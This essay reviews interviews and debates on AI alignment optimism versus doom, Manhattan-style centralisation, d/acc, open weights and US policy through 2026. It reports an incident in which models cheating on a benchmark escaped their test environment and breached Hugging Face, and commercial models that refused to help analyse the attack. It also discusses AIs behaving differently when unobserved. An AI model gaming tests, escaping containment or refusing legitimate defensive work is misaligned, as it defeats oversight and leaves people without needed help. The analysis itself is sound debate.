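Pope thinks the comparison is almost worthless. Evolution changes genes, which only set up a brain that must then learn everything itself. Gradient descent changes the learned mind directly, and developers can correct bad behavior when they see it. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, similarly criticizes them for offering an analogy instead of a falsifiable theory.

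Pope is right that contraception is weak evidence about how training an AI will go. But he accepts the pessimists' general point that a mind's goals can differ from the target of its training. He told AXRP that GPT-4 doesn't have the goal of predicting text accurately, even though OpenAI trained it to do so. He finds this reassuring, because it makes a single-minded AI less likely. A pessimist can conclude from the same fact that nobody knows which goals training will produce.

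Pope's own remedy was to copy the process by which people acquire their values. Nobody can list everything people value, but imitating the process may reproduce some of what a list would miss. He thought language models already came close, because people and models both learn mostly by predicting what comes next, with a little reward added. Byrnes objects that children become kind largely because evolution gave them social drives, and nobody yet knows how to write those down. RLHF teaches a model what adults like, which isn't the same as giving it those drives.

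### From GPT back towards AlphaZero

Earlier in the interview, Jaffee had asked whether it matters that the most capable systems look like GPT and not AlphaZero. Shapira was surprised by how much language models could do without being fully general problem solvers, but it hadn't changed his view of where AI would end up. He compared them to aircraft, saying that there are many interesting ways to fly inside the atmosphere but that getting around the universe requires something like a rocket.

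How developers reach AGI affects what they know when they get there. Byrnes said that if future AI learned the way language models do, he would find many of the optimists' claims plausible, though often the pessimists' claims too. But he expected a different kind of AI, one that keeps learning as it thinks. Developers couldn't repeat an experiment on it exactly, because even reading the morning newspaper between runs would have changed it.

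The best models of 2026 are still language models, but labs now train them partly by trial and error, as AlphaZero was trained. In 2023 Pope could describe reward as a small addition to prediction. In the newer training that Dwarkesh Patel described, models attempt mathematics and coding problems and are rewarded for solving them, whether or not a decent person would have used the same methods. The more of a model's behaviour comes from this training, the less reassuring it is that the model first learned from text that reflects human kindness.

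Byrnes would stay pessimistic even if alignment had an easy technical solution, because somebody who wants to get rich or win a war may build an AI that wants the same thing badly enough to disobey. Pope argues that developers can control AI, but his argument does little to address the risk from developers who choose not to.

### Knowing what people want and caring about it

Soares accused the optimists of confusing the claim that an AI will understand what people want, which he thinks is obvious, with the claim that it will care. Pope replied in the same exchange that he and Belrose had meant that human values are easy for an AI to learn and also easy to connect to its decisions, so they expect AI to be aligned before it is capable enough to destroy civilisation.

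Soares expects the connection between what an AI cares about and what people want to fail later. The two might match during training, but the match could break down once the AI is more capable and has real ways to act against people. He imagines an AI trained to think like the mathematician John von Neumann. It might reason, as von Neumann could have in its place, that it isn't human, and then consider how far its real motives overlap with those of the people using it.

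Good behaviour from today's models can't settle this, because Soares and Pope both expect it. Soares adds that first theories often fail in new conditions, as Newton's mechanics did at very high energies. Scientists normally learn from the failure and try again, but he thinks they wouldn't get a second try with a superintelligence. Pope's argument about AIs picking up good values early helps only if they keep those values as they become more capable.

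The optimists can cite an experiment by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic, who had AI agents try to reduce measurable alignment failures in small models (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, August 2026). Each agent took one failure, searched the literature, proposed a method and trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip. It then revised the method over many rounds, based on the model's scores on safety tests. The agents couldn't just train the small model to copy a stronger one.

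If AI can do this, alignment methods may keep improving along with AI's abilities, as Pope suggests with his comparison to car suspension. But the agents could check their fixes against a benchmark. Anthropic cites this as one reason the work is comparatively safe to automate, since an AI's mistakes could go unnoticed on tasks that depend on human judgement. Shapira never denied that training works when people can reliably score the result. Even with a good score, researchers still have to find out whether a model that passes also behaves well when it doesn't detect a test.

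## Should AI be accelerated, opened up or centralised?

Some people who doubt that alignment methods will hold want to slow AI down and either ban the most powerful systems or let only a trusted group build them. Jaffee asked Shapira whether this would concentrate too much power. Shapira said it would and called the plan "fraught with peril", but thought the alternative was worse.

Shapira's ideal was a Manhattan Project for AI, like the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. Top scientists would work together and treat unaligned AI as the enemy in a war. He thought they would have a chance of solving alignment before AI became too capable, though he admitted that the idea was unthinkable in 2023 because people didn't realise they were in a war. His critics assumed that companies must make a profit and that China will compete, and he asked why he couldn't also assume that AI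 will kill everyone.

Whether this bargain looks worthwhile depends heavily on P(doom). Suppose a central project would halve the risk of doom but bring a 5 per cent chance of a permanent tyranny that is about as bad. At Shapira's P(doom) of 50 per cent, the project would cut the risk of doom by 25 percentage points and add a 5-point risk of tyranny. At the 1 per cent that Pope and Belrose gave, it would cut the risk of doom by only half a point and add the same risk of tyranny. Two people who fear tyranny equally can therefore reasonably disagree about the project.

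The original Manhattan Project also failed to keep its secrets from Soviet spies, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. A trained model is a file, so a thief who copies it needs only the chips to run it, whereas a stolen bomb design was useless without uranium or plutonium and enormous factories.

The wartime project was fast, secret and run by a government. With AI, how fast to build, who may hold the weights and who decides are separate choices. For example, a government could build slowly and publish everything, or a private company could build quickly in secret.

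### Speeding up the defences

Buterin's d/acc would speed up some technologies without handing AI to a trusted group. The "d" stands for defence, decentralisation and democracy. His essay objected that many people who worry about AI are in effect proposing a minimal world government for it. Jaffee listed four areas from the essay: information security, cybersecurity, defences against disease, and large-scale physical defence, which covers resilient infrastructure and the military.

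Shapira liked how the essay framed the problem but found little in it that would solve the problem. If the AI that defends you is a general problem solver, he said, nothing contains it, and a tiny change could make it lethal. This objection applies much less to defences such as air filters that remove viruses and well-designed power grids, which can't rapidly improve themselves. These would help most against people who misuse AI, but they might do little against a superintelligence, which is what worries Shapira most.

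Jaffee then asked about an AI only slightly more powerful than people. Shapira said developers would be getting as close as they dared to foom, or runaway self-improvement, and then trying to stop, which he believed was OpenAI's plan. Nobody knows at what point foom would start, so each step towards it leaves less room for error. A hacker could steal and alter the system or break into the service customers use to access it, or the knowledge of how to build it could spread.

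An incident in July 2026 gave both sides some support. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), OpenAI models trying to cheat on a benchmark broke out of a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Containment failed, as Shapira had feared, though the models didn't foom. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial closed models refused to help on security grounds, so it used open models that it could run itself. Buterin wanted defenders to use AI that no outside company could withhold, and this was a small example.

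### The case for speed

Perry Metzger was an early supporter of extropianism, a movement that flourished in the 1990s and whose members hoped technology would overcome ageing, death and other human limits. In their 2024 interview, Jaffee asked him whether extropianism was the same as e/acc. The two movements at least have people in common. Guillaume Verdon, a founder of e/acc, is on the board of Metzger's lobbying group, Alliance for the Future, according to its *About Us* page.

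In its founding manifesto, the Alliance for the Future describes AI as a set of statistical methods that every company will use, and argues that licensing it would be like licensing mathematics. Like a16z, Jaffee's employer, the group wants the law to punish harmful uses such as fraud, and it warns that established companies will use licensing to shut out newer ones. Punishing the culprit afterwards makes sense for fraud, but it can't work for a disaster that leaves nobody alive to prosecute. The group dismisses fears of such a disaster as panic, without giving an argument.

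Jaffee and Metzger spent ten minutes on China. The manifesto argues that America is never more than a decade from losing its technological lead, and that it won the Second World War and the Cold War by accelerating technologies with military uses, "not restricting them". The atomic bomb only partly supports this argument, because the United States restricted it while accelerating it, which is a case for building fast but not for building in the open.

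Jaffee also asked Metzger what happens if attacking is easier than defending. This matters to anyone who wants to spread AI widely, because giving everybody the same tool would then help attackers more, since one of them needs to succeed only once. Buterin has replied that strong defences in one field can make up for weak ones in another. That may be true of conventional war, where an army has many ways to protect a country, but good cybersecurity won't stop a bioengineered virus.

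Robin Hanson questions whether being succeeded by AI would be a catastrophe. He argued on his blog in 2023 that much of the fear of AI is fear of the future in general, because our descendants will differ greatly from us with or without AI. On this view, AIs are descendants too. Jaffee asked what happens if people don't see them that way.

The comparison is most convincing for ems, the computer copies of human brains in Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, because each begins as a particular person. It is weaker for language models, which inherit human writing but nobody's memories or attachments. How the succession happens also matters, since parents usually accept that their children will outlive them and think differently, but wouldn't accept being killed by them. Hanson's argument is therefore a better answer to people who fear a strange future than to people who, like Shapira, expect to die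 in it.

### What became of the Alliance

The Alliance was still active in 2026, though its website lists Brian Chau, its former executive director, among its alumni. Alliance for the Future's *AFTF Applauds the National Policy Framework for AI* praised President Trump for seeking one national policy in place of fifty. The group also signed a letter organised by Americans for Prosperity, which asked Congress to temporarily block certain state AI laws. It explained in *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* that conflicting state rules favour big companies. The tone is milder than the manifesto's. The group now accepts that AI should be governed and argues about which level of government should do it.

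Its theory that established companies want regulation has held up less well. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (2025) that OpenAI's president was helping lead a $100 million campaign against tougher AI laws. Big companies may still welcome particular rules that hurt their rivals.

### Who ends up with the power

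After his interview with Jaffee, Paul Buchheit discussed centralisation and open source again on Lightcone, a podcast from Y Combinator, the startup investor where he had been a managing partner. In the episode *Gmail Creator Paul Buchheit On AGI, Open Source Models, Freedom* (2024), he called AI the most powerful technology people have invented and asked, "where does that power go?" He wanted a coalition in favour of freedom and open source, according to Ochtarcus' transcript.

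Open weights spread power, but less evenly than the word "open" suggests, because somebody still has to pay for the chips. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 27 per cent of developers named high computing costs as a challenge in using open models. The best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top score on a widely used index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. Mozilla campaigns for open source, so it had at least as much reason as others to play these limits down.

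In July 2024, Jaffee talked to Alec Stapp about "The Project", which is what the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had a month earlier called the government AGI effort he expected. Stapp's think tank, the Institute for Progress, has published an essay on reusing the model of Operation Warp Speed, in which the American government paid private companies to develop COVID vaccines quickly. An AGI programme on this model would be fast, and the government would set its aims, but several companies could do the work. It would be less centralised than Shapira's project, but the government would have less control over a company that decided to go further than planned.

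Luke Drago, who spoke to Jaffee in spring 2025, thinks AI could concentrate power even if it does exactly what its owners want. He and Rudolf Laine wrote the essay series "The Intelligence Curse", named after the resource curse, in which a government that lives off oil has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them because it doesn't depend on their taxes. The Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025) summarises the argument that if AI does most of the work, companies and governments lose much of their reason to invest in people. Drago and Laine told the Limitless Podcast that this could remove the incentives that gave rise to liberal democracy.

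The oil comparison also suggests how a country might escape. Norway was already a strong democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. But Norway still needed its people to work, whereas the economy Drago describes would not. He and Laine want defences against AI catastrophe, so that governments have less excuse to centralise AI. They also want tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, a privacy-preserving AI company, so he has a commercial interest in part of the remedy.

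These guests don't divide neatly into two camps. Stapp and Metzger both want faster progress, but Stapp's institute looks for ways government can speed it up, while Metzger's group was founded to resist government overreach. Pope thinks alignment is mostly solved but still worries about too few people controlling AI. Drago and Shapira both take catastrophe seriously, but the trusted group Shapira would accept is close to what Drago fears.

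### Open weights in December 2026

The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found it 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Major open releases have trailed by roughly two to six months since 2024, with no steady trend. Raschka notes that the closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the true gap could be longer.

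This is a problem for a trusted group that hopes to slow down alone. If it stopped today, the best open model might catch up with its public products within a few months. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, its makers can't update or withdraw it, an objection that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has raised to very capable open models. Shapira worried about a hacker stealing a powerful AI and changing it, but a hacker could change an open-weight model without having to steal it.

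The gap is useful for d/acc because it gives defenders who can use the best closed models about three months to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can run similar models without a company monitoring them. Whether that is enough time depends on the defence. A software company may be able to fix a flaw in a week, but a country can't refit its hospitals with air filters in three months.

Metzger's two causes, openness and beating China, have become harder to reconcile. According to Mozilla, seven of the ten models that processed the most text in August on OpenRouter, a service that sends users' requests to different models, were Chinese open models. Supporters of American open models, including a16z, conclude that America should release better ones. But China could use those models too. Restricting American releases wouldn't keep open models from the public, because people could still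 download Chinese ones.

Something like Buchheit's coalition now exists. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter of 24 July 2026, compared open weights to the open-source software of the 1980s. Y Combinator, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia signed it (TechForge, 2026), and Google and OpenAI joined within days, but Anthropic did not. Axios attributed the split to how the companies make money, since Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models. However, OpenAI signed even though it also sells closed models.

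The letter's comparison with software is weaker than it looks, because programmers can read open-source code but nobody can read a model's parameters in the same way. Lambert (2026) explains in *Open Language Models* that full open source also includes the training data and code. Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases supplied the training-data information that the standard definition requires. Outsiders can run and alter these models, but they can't fully check how the developers made them.

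The US government has so far mostly left open models alone. In August 2026 the White House exempted American open models from its voluntary pre-release tests, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (2026). The tests cover closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, although officials may add open models that make a breakthrough, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). By October the government had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to its export blacklist for allegedly copying American models by training on their outputs, as Zhou noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026).

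The exemption is defensible while open models are behind, because tests on closed models give some warning of what open ones will soon be able to do. But it means open models aren't tested before people download them, which is the last chance to keep a dangerous ability from the public. A company can still fix a closed model after release if the testers missed something.
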